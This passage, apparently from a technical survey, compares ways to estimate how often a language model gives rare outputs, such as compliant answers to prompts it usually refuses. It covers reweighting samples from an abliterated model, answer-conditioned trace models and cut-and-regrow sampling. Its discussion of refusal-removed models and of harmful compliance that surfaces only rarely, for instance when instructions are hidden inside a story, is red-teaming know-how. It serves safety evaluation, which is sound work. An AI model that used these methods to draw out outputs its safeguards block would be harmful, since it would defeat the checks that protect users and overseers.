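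The task also disadvantages direct sampling. In the simulation, prompts from the "none" group never produce a compliant answer, so direct sampling estimates exactly zero for each of them. Its AUROC therefore depends only on the share of the other prompts for which it finds at least one compliant answer. If a prompt had one compliant answer among the 100,000 reference outputs, 100,000 simulated samples would still miss it 37% of the time. The labels are uncertain for the same reason, since a prompt with a true P of 1 in 100,000 can easily end up in the "none" group.

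The post plots the extrapolated and measured rates for some randomly chosen prompts, but doesn't summarize the errors. The reference data would be enough to do so, because 100,000 outputs can measure a P of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10%. The loss proposed by Parulekar and Liu could score the extrapolated rates directly. They add that the choice of estimator should depend on its use, since one that errs on the high side may be better for auditing catastrophic risks.

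### Why reweighting the variant's outputs did worse

For comparison, Pernice and Aranguri used importance sampling with the abliterated model as the proposal. This ranked the prompts much less well than extrapolation did.

The variant complies often, but its compliant outputs probably differ too much from the target's, because editing the weights affects the whole answer, including tokens unrelated to refusing. If the mismatch averaged 0.05 nats per token (an illustrative figure), a 500-token answer would accumulate 25 nats and need about 70 billion samples by the KL rule. With a realistic number of samples, the estimate would almost always be far too low, and by a different amount for each prompt, which makes the ranking unreliable.

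Self-normalised importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of outputs, did even worse. It also needs a representative sample of refusals, because they make up nearly all of the target's probability. If the variant complies 99% of the time, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no refusals, in which case the estimate is exactly 1, whatever the true P is.

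However, the comparison leaves out the best available importance sampler. The abliterated model is equivalent to steering at full strength, without the tuning, mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues added. The blends could also serve as proposals, since the program computes the probability of every token it draws. A blend close to the target would produce fewer hits than the abliterated model, but its weights would vary much less.

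Unlike reweighting, extrapolation does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, but it has lower variance. With a few hundred outputs, this can be worthwhile, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five is more useful than an unbiased one that is nearly always thousands of times too low. But if the true curve is not straight, the extrapolated estimate is biased, and drawing more outputs at the same blends reduces only the noise, not the bias.

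### When the line should be straight

The shape of the curve is easiest to work out for an idealised path that reweights whole outputs:

p_α(x) = p_variant(x)^(1−α) · p(x)^α / Z(α)

Z(α) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Let ℓ(x) = ln(p(x)/p_variant(x)), the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for an output x. *All in the Exponential Family* (2020) gives a standard result for such paths, which is that the slope of ln Z(α) equals the average of ℓ over outputs from p_α. Applying it once to the compliant outputs and once to all outputs, then subtracting, gives the slope of the log-rate:

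slope = E_α[ℓ | compliant] − E_α[ℓ]

The line is straight if this gap stays the same all along the path. Differentiating again gives the curvature:

curvature = Var_α(ℓ | compliant) − Var_α(ℓ)

*Annealed Importance Sampling with q-Paths* (2020) notes that ln Z(α) is convex. The log-rate is a difference of two such functions, so it can curve upward or downward.

When compliance is rare, almost all outputs are refusals. The curve is then straight only if the log-ratio varies about as much among compliant answers as among refusals. It may vary more among compliant answers, which tend to be longer and more diverse. In that case, the curve flattens towards the target model and the straight-line extrapolation is too low.

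The bend may be impossible to see in the data. Suppose the curvature is 10 everywhere and the fit covers blends from 0.2 to 0.5. Within that range, the rates differ from a straight line by about 6%, much less than the sampling noise, but at α = 1 the extrapolated probability is about eight times too low.

A real program can't sample from the idealised path, because computing Z(α) requires a sum over all possible outputs. Blending logits approximates the path by normalising at each token instead, as Liu and colleagues explain. The product of these normalisers depends on the text, and it is smaller where the two models' predictions differ more. The token-level blend therefore gives more probability than the idealised path does to outputs where the predictions differ at many tokens. It also can't reduce the probability of an opening that both models rate as likely to account for differences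 that come later.

Multiplying two distributions' whole-string probabilities can give very different scores from multiplying and renormalising at each token. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared the two methods on 200 completions by combining GPT-2's predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The whole-string scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the scores under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is", but the token-level scores had a correlation of only 0.090. The token-level product gave relatively too much weight to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The predictions of a model and its abliterated copy probably differ less than those for these two prompts, so the two methods may give closer scores.

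If the models differ only in the first token, the two paths are identical. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that aligned models differ from their unaligned counterparts mostly in the first few tokens, which may help explain the nearly straight lines. However, *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that, on safety prompts, the divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer.

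Extrapolation can also miss a way of complying. Suppose the target gives plain instructions once in a million outputs and hides them in a short story once in 100,000. The variant makes plain instructions common but stories no more likely. The blends then show only the plain instructions, and the extrapolated estimate is one in a million, which is 11 times too low. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a logit blend can't recover responses that are very unlikely under both of the models it combines.

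### What a test on reasoning traces would have to show

Qwen 3 4B can answer with or without first writing a reasoning trace. Pernice and Aranguri don't say in the post which setting they used or how long the outputs were, so their results are not evidence that the method works on long traces. The procedure would need no changes for long traces. They note that it applies to any pass/fail check on the output, which could be a check on the final answer alone.

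The main risk is curvature. Over thousands of tokens, the log-ratio can vary a great deal among both compliant and refusing traces. If its variance were 110 in one group and 100 in the other, the curvature would be 10, enough for the eightfold error above. A convincing test would therefore compare predicted and measured probabilities for each prompt. When P is about 1 in 1,000, measuring it directly takes about a billion tokens per prompt, which is feasible for a handful of prompts. Running the same prompts with reasoning switched off would show how much of the error comes from the trace.

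The same experiment should measure rates at blends between the last fitted point and the target, where a bend would appear. There is also a cheaper check. For the token-level blend, the exact slope of the log-rate at any α is the average, over compliant outputs, of this sum:

Σ_t (ℓ_t − average of ℓ_t under the blend)

Here ℓ_t is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for token t, and the average is over the tokens the blend could have drawn at that point. The program already has the logits needed to compute this average. If the slopes at two blends clearly differ, the line is not straight, but the sum gets noisier as traces get longer.

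Finally, someone would have to read the target's own compliant traces and compare them with those from the blends. Like EleutherAI's fine-tuned copy, an abliterated model might skip the reasoning that usually leads the target to the behaviour. The trend measured on the blends would then be for a different kind of trace from the target's.

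## Models fine-tuned to write traces that reach a given answer

The ideal proposal is the trace posterior, which depends on the rare answer a*. A steered or abliterated model is not given a*. A model fine-tuned to take the prompt c and a* as input and write a trace r that ends in a* might match the posterior more closely. This proposal is written q(r | c, a*), and its importance weights are exact, as they are for a steered model.

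Several research groups have fine-tuned models to write traces that reach a given answer, but they did so to train better reasoners, not to estimate the probability of rare answers. Most of these groups use approximations that are harmless in training but make it impossible to estimate P.

### TRICE and the guide that pasted in the answer

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the trace as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that one has to average over. Their method, TRICE, tunes a model to increase ln P for the correct answers to a set of training questions. If each trace settles its answer, the gradient is an average over the trace posterior:

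∇ ln P = Σ_r q*(r) · ∇ ln p(r | c)

TRICE therefore needs samples from the posterior, and it gets them from a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the previous one:

1. For each question, store one trace from a "guide", a model that may see the correct answer.
2. At each training step, have the main model write a new trace without seeing the answer.
3. If the new trace ends in the correct answer, store it in place of the old one. Otherwise keep the old one.

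The chain takes an average of 1/P steps to replace a trace, so TRICE finds traces that end in a rare answer no faster than direct sampling does.

TRICE worked well as a training method when Phan and colleagues used it to tune a prompt for Google's PaLM 2-M on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It found a correct trace for 98.8% of the training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful traces. Test accuracy was 74.7% with TRICE and 53.5% with STaR. A simpler method, which draws several traces per step and keeps the correct ones, did slightly better on GSM8K, at 77.9%, but worse on a set of 27 other reasoning tasks.

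A failed experiment by Phan and colleagues is more relevant to estimating P. They first tried to train the guide as well, with reweighted wake-sleep, which draws several traces from the guide, weights each by w · s, and trains both models on the weighted traces. The traces became shorter and shorter until some runs produced empty ones.

Their explanation is that when the two models give a token different probabilities, the ratio of those probabilities is usually below one, but rare large ratios bring the average weight back up to one. A small sample misses these large ratios, so longer traces appear to have lower weights and training favours short ones. An estimate of P from the same sample would be too low for the same reason.

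Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but the guide then learned another shortcut. It copied the main model's ordinary reasoning almost to the end, then gave the correct answer regardless of what the reasoning supported. The main model would almost never produce such a trace. In one run, the KL divergence from the guide to the main model was about 0.61 nats before the final answer section and 42.5 nats within it. A trace with a log-weight of −43 has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

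*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) pursues the same target with a different method, GFlowNet fine-tuning, which trains a model to sample outputs in proportion to a given score. If the score is p(r | c) · s(r), a perfectly trained model would sample from the trace posterior.

### The evidence lower bound

Most of these training methods maximise a lower bound on ln P. The bound follows from the identity w(r) · s(r) = P · q*(r)/q(r). Taking logarithms and averaging over traces from the proposal gives

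E_q[ln(w · s)] = ln P − KL(q || q*)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is at most ln P. This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It is usually written as

E_q[ln s(r)] − KL(q || p)

The first term rewards traces that lead to the answer, and the second penalises traces that the target model is unlikely to write. If every trace makes a* certain, the first term is zero and the bound is −KL(q || p). For a P of 1 in 100,000, the bound is −11.5 nats when q is the trace posterior. For a guide that pastes in the answer with a KL(q || p) of 43 nats, the bound is −43 nats, which is more than 31 nats lower.

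The ELBO falls short of ln P by KL(q || q*), which averages over traces from the proposal. The KL rule uses the reverse divergence, KL(q* || q), which averages over traces from the posterior. A proposal can therefore miss some routes to the answer and still have a high ELBO. In the earlier toy example, routes B and C accounted for 31% and 69% of P. A proposal that always took route B would have an ELBO only 1.2 nats below ln P, but KL(q* || q) would be infinite. Its estimate would settle at 31% of P, with a perfect effective sample size. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) proves that this can happen however large the missing share is.

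### Why the log of the average is too low

Drawing K traces and averaging their weights before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound:

L_K = E[ln((1/K) · Σ w(r_k) · s(r_k))] ≤ ln P

To see why it is still too low, write the average as P · (1 + ε), where ε is the relative error. The average of ε is zero because the importance sampling estimator is unbiased. But ln(1 + ε) is never greater than ε, so its average can't be above zero. The logarithm loses more from an underestimate than it gains from an equally large overestimate. For small errors, ln(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2, so the gap is about half the variance of ε:

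ln P − L_K ≈ (relative variance of w · s) / (2K)

For example, suppose w · s is half of P for 90% of traces and 5.5 times P for the other 10%. Then the average is P, and the relative variance is 2.25.

| Traces averaged (K) | Gap below ln P (nats) | Estimate implied by L_K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 36% too low |
| 8 | 0.14 | 13% too low |
| 100 | 0.011 | 1% too low |

The gap closes much more slowly when the weights vary a lot. If the log-weights are normally distributed and the single-trace gap is 40 nats, averaging eight traces still leaves a gap of about 29 nats.

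Unlike its logarithm, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of P for any K, even K = 1. Someone who wants to estimate P should therefore pool all the traces and average their weights once, instead of averaging the logarithms of separate batch averages. If the weights vary widely, though, the pooled average will still usually be too low.

Even a poor proposal gives a valid lower bound from a single experiment. The importance-sampling estimate is never negative and its average is P, the answer's true probability, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20P. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower confidence bound on P, as long as the researcher fixes the proposal before drawing the traces. Sampling from a model told the answer could show that a dangerous answer has at least a certain probability, but a low estimate would not show that the answer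 is rare.

### Variational Reasoning

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, apply the multi-trace bound to traces thousands of tokens long. They are largely the same group that developed VeriFree. Their data is Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a set of 16,710 maths and code problems with long traces written by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a base model on the data to get an initial reasoning model.
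2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model to write a trace when given the question and a correct answer. This is the posterior model.
3. Have the posterior model write eight traces per question, and weight each one.
4. Train the final reasoning model on the results. The main experiments pair the highest-weighted trace for each question with the original example, while smaller experiments on 1,000 questions use all eight traces with their weights.

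In early tests, training the posterior model with the ELBO did not work well. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model can collapse into shortcuts such as leaking the answer into the trace. They therefore minimise KL(q* || q), the divergence in the KL rule. In their algorithm, the reasoning model writes traces without access to the answer, and the posterior model learns to imitate them, with more weight on traces that tend to give correct answers. Because the posterior model learns from the reasoning model's successes, it is less likely to develop shortcuts.

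One published example suggests that models fine-tuned this way can write natural traces. The posterior model receives a geometry question and a full solution showing that the answer is "rectangle". Its trace starts with an attempt to solve the problem, rules out the other options one by one, and later returns to the possibility that the answer is "square". But "rectangle" is the correct answer to an easy question, so the example is weak evidence about how the model would explain a rare wrong answer.

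When they weight the traces, Zhou and colleagues replace both factors of w · s with substitutes.

They raise the probability ratio w to the power of one over the trace length, which gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. They acknowledge that this reduces the variance but adds some bias. The replacement is reasonable for training, but it removes nearly all the information needed to estimate P. For a 5,000-token trace with a log-ratio of −50 nats, the exact ratio is about 2 × 10⁻²², but the replacement is 0.99. Averaging such weights would give roughly the share of the posterior model's traces that lead to the answer. If half of them do, the result is about 0.5, whether P is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion.

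They sample eight answers after each trace and replace s with the share that a checker marks as correct. The likelihood of one reference answer is a poor substitute for this measured accuracy because it falls as the answer gets longer. They found a strong correlation between answer length and log-likelihood, and another between trace length and the log-ratio. In an experiment with 1,000 questions and a 7-billion-parameter model, using measured accuracy gave an average maths score of 45.4%, against 43.0% for the raw likelihood. A geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities did as well as measured accuracy.

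The table shows the average score on five maths benchmarks for models trained with the accuracy-based weights. The baseline models used the same original data.

| Starting model | Original traces only | With the posterior model's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70.3% | 72.0% |

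The 4-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 55.7% to 48.2% when the initial reasoning model wrote the extra traces without seeing the answer. The final 7-billion-parameter models wrote about 5,700 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 18,000 on the harder AIME 2024 competition. The experiments show that answer-conditioned traces are useful training data for models that reason at length, but they don't measure how closely the traces follow the trace posterior.

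### Why training can ignore the trace ratio

Training methods usually divide the weights for each question by their sum, so any common factor cancels. If a question has eight traces and all their weights are 10¹⁵ times too small, the trained model is unaffected, but an estimate of P from those weights would be 10¹⁵ times too low.

*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) omits the trace ratio. It trains Qwen3-8B to explain the moves of expert programs, mostly in simplified forms of poker. The model receives a game state and a hint that roughly describes the expert's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations. The method keeps up to two that make the model more likely to choose the expert's action than its own reasoning does. It then trains the model both to reason without the hint and to write explanations with it, for three rounds.

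In the notation used here, they split the weight as

w · s = P · (s(r)/P) · (p(r | c)/q(r | c, a*))

and keep only s(r)/P, the factor by which the trace raises the probability of the action. They argue that the last ratio measures how far the proposal exploited the answer when writing the trace, not whether the trace helps to decide the action. That is a good reason to drop it when choosing explanations to learn from, but an estimate of P has to correct for exactly this exploitation.

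Yang and colleagues also tested for one kind of copying and found that explanations quoting the expert's exact probabilities raised the probability of the action less, on average, than those that didn't. In Flop Hold'em, a poker game with about a billion decision points, the trained model's KL divergence from the expert was 0.0019, compared with 0.0053 for a method that learned from the model's own best attempts. Neither result measures how likely the model is to write these explanations without the hint.

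Other methods also differ from the trace posterior. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model guided by the answer to find shorter reasoning. A preference for short traces makes a proposal worse if the target model usually reaches the answer by a long route. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that training on traces written with the answer in view creates a mismatch, because the final model won't have the answer when it is used. Estimating P avoids that problem, since the proposal can always see a* and the weight corrects for it. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026), a paper on robot control, defines the full weight but uses it to select useful reasoning.

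### When the answer is rare

The training method in *Variational Reasoning* needs traces from the target model that end in the chosen answer. If P is 1 in 100,000, collecting 1,000 such traces takes about 100 million runs. But 100 such traces are enough to estimate P to within 10% by direct sampling. Training a proposal this way for one rare answer to one prompt is therefore pointless unless the proposal can then be used for other prompts or answers.

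A model that takes the answer as an input might generalise in this way. Every run of the target model provides a training example for whatever answer it happened to reach. One could collect runs on many prompts and train a single model to reconstruct each trace from its prompt and answer. For a given prompt, the training loss is then, up to a constant,

Σ_a P(a | c) · KL(trace posterior for a || q(r | c, a))

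Because of the factor P(a | c), an answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 contributes almost nothing to training. The model would learn how the target reaches common answers and would have to extrapolate to write traces for rare ones.

There is some evidence of generalisation across questions, though only with correct answers as hints. Zhou and colleagues trained a posterior model on 15,710 questions and used it to write traces for 1,000 others. The final model's average maths score was 45.7%, about the same as the 45.4% it reached when the posterior model had also trained on those 1,000 questions.

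When the given answer is wrong and rare, the fine-tuned model may write a justification for it instead of the mistake the target model would make. Suppose a problem's correct answer is 7 apples and a* is 6. When the target model answers 6, it has usually made an arithmetic slip. The fine-tuned model might instead argue that one apple is rotten and shouldn't count. This argument reliably leads to 6, so s(r) is close to 1, but the target model would almost never write it. If the log-ratio for such traces is about −30 nats, the estimate of P will be around 10⁻¹³ instead of 10⁻⁵.

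Measured accuracy is less useful when the answer is rare. If the answer has a probability s(r) of 0.1% after a trace r, eight sampled answers will all miss it 99% of the time. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for an answer with m acceptable wordings, sampling an answer has a lower worst-case variance than scoring one random wording and multiplying by m, provided s(r) is at least 1/m. With 20 wordings, an s(r) of 0.1% is below that 5% threshold, and scoring one wording has a worst-case variance about 50 times lower than sampling. Scoring all 20 removes this variance.

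### From common answers to rarer ones

Training in stages could reduce the number of runs needed. A researcher could start with answers that have a probability of about 1 in 10, where direct sampling quickly provides genuine traces, and train a first proposal on those traces. That proposal would then write traces for answers with a probability of around 1 in 100. The researcher would weight these traces with the exact trace ratios, train the next proposal on them, and repeat the process for rarer answers. Reaching 1 in 100,000 takes four stages after the first. The final estimate should use fresh traces from the last proposal, because reusing its training traces could introduce bias.

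For a single prompt, the stages could use successively narrower events, such as "any wrong answer", then "an answer that is off by one", then "6". Raising s(r) to a power that gradually increases from zero to one is less useful, because if s(r) is always 0 or 1, any positive power leaves it unchanged and the first stage is as hard as the last.

Outside language modelling, *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) trains proposals over possible sets of variables for a statistical model. It tightens its training objective only when the importance weights at the current stage are balanced enough. With 30 candidate variables, its multi-sample objective gave a median effective sample size of 1,882 out of 5,000, compared with 830 for the ordinary ELBO. But choosing among 30 variables is a far smaller problem than sampling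 a trace of 10,000 tokens.

If the first stage misses a route to the answer, later stages will train on traces that miss it too, even if the weights are well balanced. Researchers could check the estimates against direct sampling at stages where the answer's probability is at least about 1 in 1,000, but not at stages where it is rarer.

No published study appears to have trained answer-conditioned proposals on answers in order of rarity, or to have reported how widely their exact trace weights vary. LeAct's three rounds all use the same game states. Measuring the variation in weights would take little extra work, because *Variational Reasoning* already scored about 134,000 traces under both models. Those scores would give exact weights if the geometric mean were omitted and the posterior model's probabilities were recomputed at the sampling temperature of 0.7. For questions that the initial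 model solves half the time, the average of w · s should be about 0.5. An average of 10⁻¹⁵ would mean that the proposal had already failed on common answers.

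## Cutting and regrowing text: the Nottingham rare-event study

Jake McAllister Dorman and four colleagues at the University of Nottingham avoid the mismatch between the target model and a steered or fine-tuned proposal by having the target model write all the text. Their paper, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapts a method from statistical physics. A program cuts a text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or discards the result depending on a score. They tested the method on short children's stories, without reasoning traces.

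### Tilting the distribution

The method needs a number φ(x) that a program can compute for any output x, such as how hard the text is to read. The tilted distribution multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends on this number:

p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(−λ · φ(x)) / Z(λ)

A negative λ makes high values of φ more common, and a positive λ makes low values more common. Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one and equals the average of exp(−λ · φ(x)) over ordinary outputs. Outputs with the same φ, including extreme ones, keep the relative probabilities they have in the target model.

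Suppose φ is normally distributed over ordinary outputs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million outputs. Setting λ = −5 shifts the mean to 5, so half of all outputs exceed 5.

### Cut, regrow, accept or reject

Nobody can draw from the tilted distribution directly, because Z(λ) is a sum over all possible outputs. Dorman and colleagues use transition path sampling, a form of the Metropolis–Hastings random walk that Wu and Hilton ran over prompts. It has four steps:

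1. Generate an output x with the target model.
2. Pick a cut point uniformly at random, keep the text before it, and have the target model write a new ending. Call the new text x′.
3. Accept x′ with probability min(1, exp(−λ · (φ(x′) − φ(x)))). After a rejection, keep x and count it again.
4. Repeat from step 2.

If the texts vary in length, the exponential also needs a factor of (old length)/(new length), because a random cut is less likely to fall at any given position in a longer text.

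The ICML talk on *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* gives a small example. The prompt is "The sky is", and the sampler favours text that is hard to read. The current text has a difficulty score of −3.86. The model rewrites the ending to get "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26, so the sampler always accepts it. The next proposal ends in "radiant and cloudy" and scores 0.91. Its acceptance probability is 0.87, which corresponds to λ = −0.1. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.94, and rejects the change.

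The acceptance rule contains no token probabilities. A Metropolis–Hastings rule normally includes the ratio of the two texts' probabilities and the ratio of the chances of proposing each text from the other. Here both texts share a beginning and the target model writes both endings, so these ratios cancel exactly. Token-level mismatch therefore can't build up over a long trace, and slight differences between two programs' token probabilities don't matter. According to the talk, the method needs no access to the model's weights, but the user must be able to have the model continue a text from any cut point.

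### From tilted samples to ordinary probabilities

To convert tilted samples back into probabilities, one needs Z(λ). For two neighbouring tilts, the ratio is an ordinary average:

Z(λ₂)/Z(λ₁) = average of exp(−(λ₂ − λ₁) · φ(x)), over outputs at tilt λ₁

Z(0) is 1, so multiplying these ratios along a series of tilts gives Z at each tilt. Each ratio is easy to estimate if the two tilts are close together.

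Umbrella sampling makes better use of the data by treating the outputs from all tilts as one sample from a mixture. Each output gets the weight

w_mix(x) = 1 / Σ_k [α_k · exp(−λ_k · φ(x)) / Z(λ_k)]

where α_k is the share of the outputs that came from tilt k. The unknown Z values appear in the weights, but they also have to satisfy one equation per tilt: the average of w_mix(x) · exp(−λ_j · φ(x)) over the whole sample must equal Z(λ_j). The Multistate Bennett Acceptance Ratio (MBAR), a method from computational chemistry, solves these equations together. The probability of any event is then the sum of w_mix over the outputs where it occurs, divided by the total number of outputs.

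This works only if neighbouring tilts produce some of the same values of φ. Dorman and colleagues measure this overlap and require a value of at least 0.03.

### The results on children's stories

The target was TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes simple stories. The researchers chose two properties: the automated readability index, which measures text complexity by the length of words and sentences, and the log-probability of the whole completion.

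For each property, they ran chains towards both high and low values, strengthening the tilt in stages so that each stage started near its target distribution. They then compared the result with direct sampling that used about the same number of tokens.

| | Direct sampling | Tilted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 4.2 million | about 8 million |
| Tokens generated per completion | 100 | 50 on average |
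| Total tokens | about 420 million | just over 400 million |

The tilted runs need fewer tokens per completion because a random cut keeps half the text on average. The total includes 200,000 direct samples, which the researchers added to cover ordinary values.

In 4.2 million direct samples, a single hit corresponds to a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The talk reports estimates as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples and describes this as a 10⁸-fold improvement. That figure appears to compare a million samples with the 10¹⁴ direct samples needed to see such an event once. With the eight million completions in the table, the factor would be closer to 10⁷. Both factors reflect how small a probability the method can estimate, not how accurate the estimates are.

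Dorman and colleagues computed 96% confidence intervals by resampling whole chains and repeating the full calculation 100 times. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower relative to the estimate than those from direct sampling. But some tail probabilities differed by nearly 100% between estimates from the full chains and estimates from the first half of each chain. The researchers conclude that the tail estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. The differences were often about as large as the confidence intervals, which suggests that the chains had not fully settled and that the intervals understate the error. The smallest values have no independent check because direct sampling found no outputs there.

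The Nottingham researchers repeated the readability experiment on four other prompts with shorter chains. Tilted sampling reached further into the tails in nearly every case, but for one prompt it did worse than direct sampling at the low end. A schedule of tilts that suits one prompt may therefore fail on another.

The hard-to-read stories were mostly gibberish. One is about a friend named "Trurururu" and then repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The index counts this as a very long word, and the model gives the repetition a high probability once it has started. Chains with a strong tilt often got stuck in such text because any new ending would score lower. A sampler that tilts towards a rough measure of harm could likewise get stuck on outputs that score high without being harmful.

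### Something to climb

Dorman and colleagues warn that tilting doesn't work on a yes-or-no property. Suppose φ is 1 if a trace ends in the rare answer a* and 0 otherwise, and the answer's probability P is 1 in 100,000. Until the chain reaches such a trace, every text scores 0, so the sampler accepts every change, and only about one new ending in 100,000 gives a*, whatever the tilt. They suggest tilting towards a graded substitute, such as the number of words that hint at unsafe content.

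For a reasoning trace, a natural choice is φ(r) = −ln s(r), where s(r) is the probability of a* after the trace. The tilted distribution becomes

p_λ(r) = p(r | c) · s(r)^λ / Z(λ)

This is the target model at λ = 0 and the trace posterior at λ = 1. The posterior's normalising constant Z(1) is P, so MBAR would give the answer's probability directly. This adaptation is inferred from the formulas and appears untested in published experiments.

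It could save a lot of computation if s(r) varies smoothly. Suppose ln s(r) is roughly normal, with a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 3, so that P is about 1 in 100,000. Averaging s(r) over ordinary traces would take about 810,000 traces to reach a 10% relative error. With tilts of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, about 300 independent traces at each tilt, or 1,200 in total, are enough for the same error.

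As with training in stages, the gain disappears if traces determine their answer, because the chain then has no intermediate levels to move through. Cutting the trace at several points, forcing an answer at each, and averaging the log-probabilities of a* might give a finer scale. The estimate would still be correct, because the weights can use any φ, and P is the average of w_mix(r) · s(r) over all the sampled traces. It is unknown whether such a score rises gradually on the way to an arithmetic slip.

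### Early cuts, late cuts and correlated samples

The 1,200 traces in the example have to be independent, but successive texts in a chain depend on each other. An early cut replaces most of the reasoning, but it discards nearly everything that gave the current trace its extreme score, so the sampler usually rejects the result. The sampler usually accepts a late cut, which changes little. Dorman and colleagues add that a cut placed uniformly at random seldom falls early enough to change the opening.

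Suppose a 10,000-token trace reaches a* through a slip at token 500, and before the slip the target model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of ending in a*. Only 5% of cuts fall before the slip, and the new trace gives a* once in 100,000 attempts. At λ = 1, the chain would switch to a different route about once in two million steps. In the meantime it would rewrite the later reasoning thousands of times, producing many traces that contain the same slip. (Splitting moves only forward through the text, so it doesn't have to undo an early choice in this way.)

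Correlation makes ordinary error bars too narrow. If ρ_k is the correlation between values k steps apart, n steps are worth about

n / (1 + 2 · Σ_k ρ_k)

independent samples. Take a chain of 20,000 steps whose correlations fade over about 2,000 steps. The denominator is about 4,000, so the chain is worth only five independent samples, and a standard error that ignored the correlation would be about 63 times too small.

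Resampling whole chains avoids this mistake because separate chains are independent, but it can't reveal a route that all of them missed. Neither can the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when they agree. Dorman and colleagues discard the samples from any tilt where this statistic reaches 1.1, as well as the first 10% of each chain.

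Their suggested remedies are untested on language models at this scale. Parallel tempering runs chains at different tilts and sometimes swaps their texts, so a stuck chain can receive a text from one that moves more freely. A model trained to fill gaps could rewrite the middle of a text and keep its ending. The sampler could also write new endings with a smaller model, a fine-tuned model or a changed prompt. The token probabilities would then no longer cancel in the acceptance rule, and the mismatch over thousands of tokens would affect how often the sampler accepts a change.

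### The same move on reasoning problems

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used cutting and regrowing to get better answers from models without further training. Dorman and colleagues call this sampler "directly analogous" to transition path sampling. It samples from the power distribution, in which each output x has probability proportional to p(x)^α. This is a tilted distribution in which φ is the log-probability and λ = 1 − α. Karan and Du use α = 4, which strongly favours outputs that already have high probability under the model.

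Their sampler builds the output in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a limit of 3,072. After adding each block, it tries 10 times to improve the text so far by cutting it at a random position and regrowing the rest, up to the end of the block. The model generates the new text at a temperature of 0.25, so the acceptance rule has to include token probabilities.

The table shows the share of MATH-500 problems solved. The last column is for models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

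| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Cut and regrow | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the sampler beat GRPO with all three models. For mathematics, most of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from the low temperature alone. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 percentage points with the first two attempts per block, by at most another 3 to 4 points up to 10 attempts, and hardly at all after that. This plateau doesn't show that the outputs follow the power distribution, because accuracy would also level off if the chain kept refining one solution. Estimating P would require the chain to visit the other solutions in the right proportions.

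There is some evidence that chains do get stuck in this way. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), whose paper is also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, observe that uniform cuts mostly rewrite local details and seldom revisit a decision such as which proof strategy to use. Their sampler cuts more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. It measures uncertainty by the entropy h_t of the next-token distribution, and the probability of cutting at token t is proportional to

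max(0, h_t − h_{t−1})^β

where β sets how strongly the jumps matter. An extra factor in the acceptance rule keeps the target distribution the same. In a simplified model where a trace is a path through a tree of decisions, they prove that the number of steps the chain needs grows with the number of decisions. With uniform cuts, it can grow with the number of tokens. *Sample Where You Struggle (2026)* uses entropy in a similar way, skipping blocks where the model is confident. Both approaches could also help a chain that tilts towards a rare answer, but an unlikely slip may occur at a token where the model was almost certain of something else. The entropy there is low, so the sampler would rarely cut at that point.

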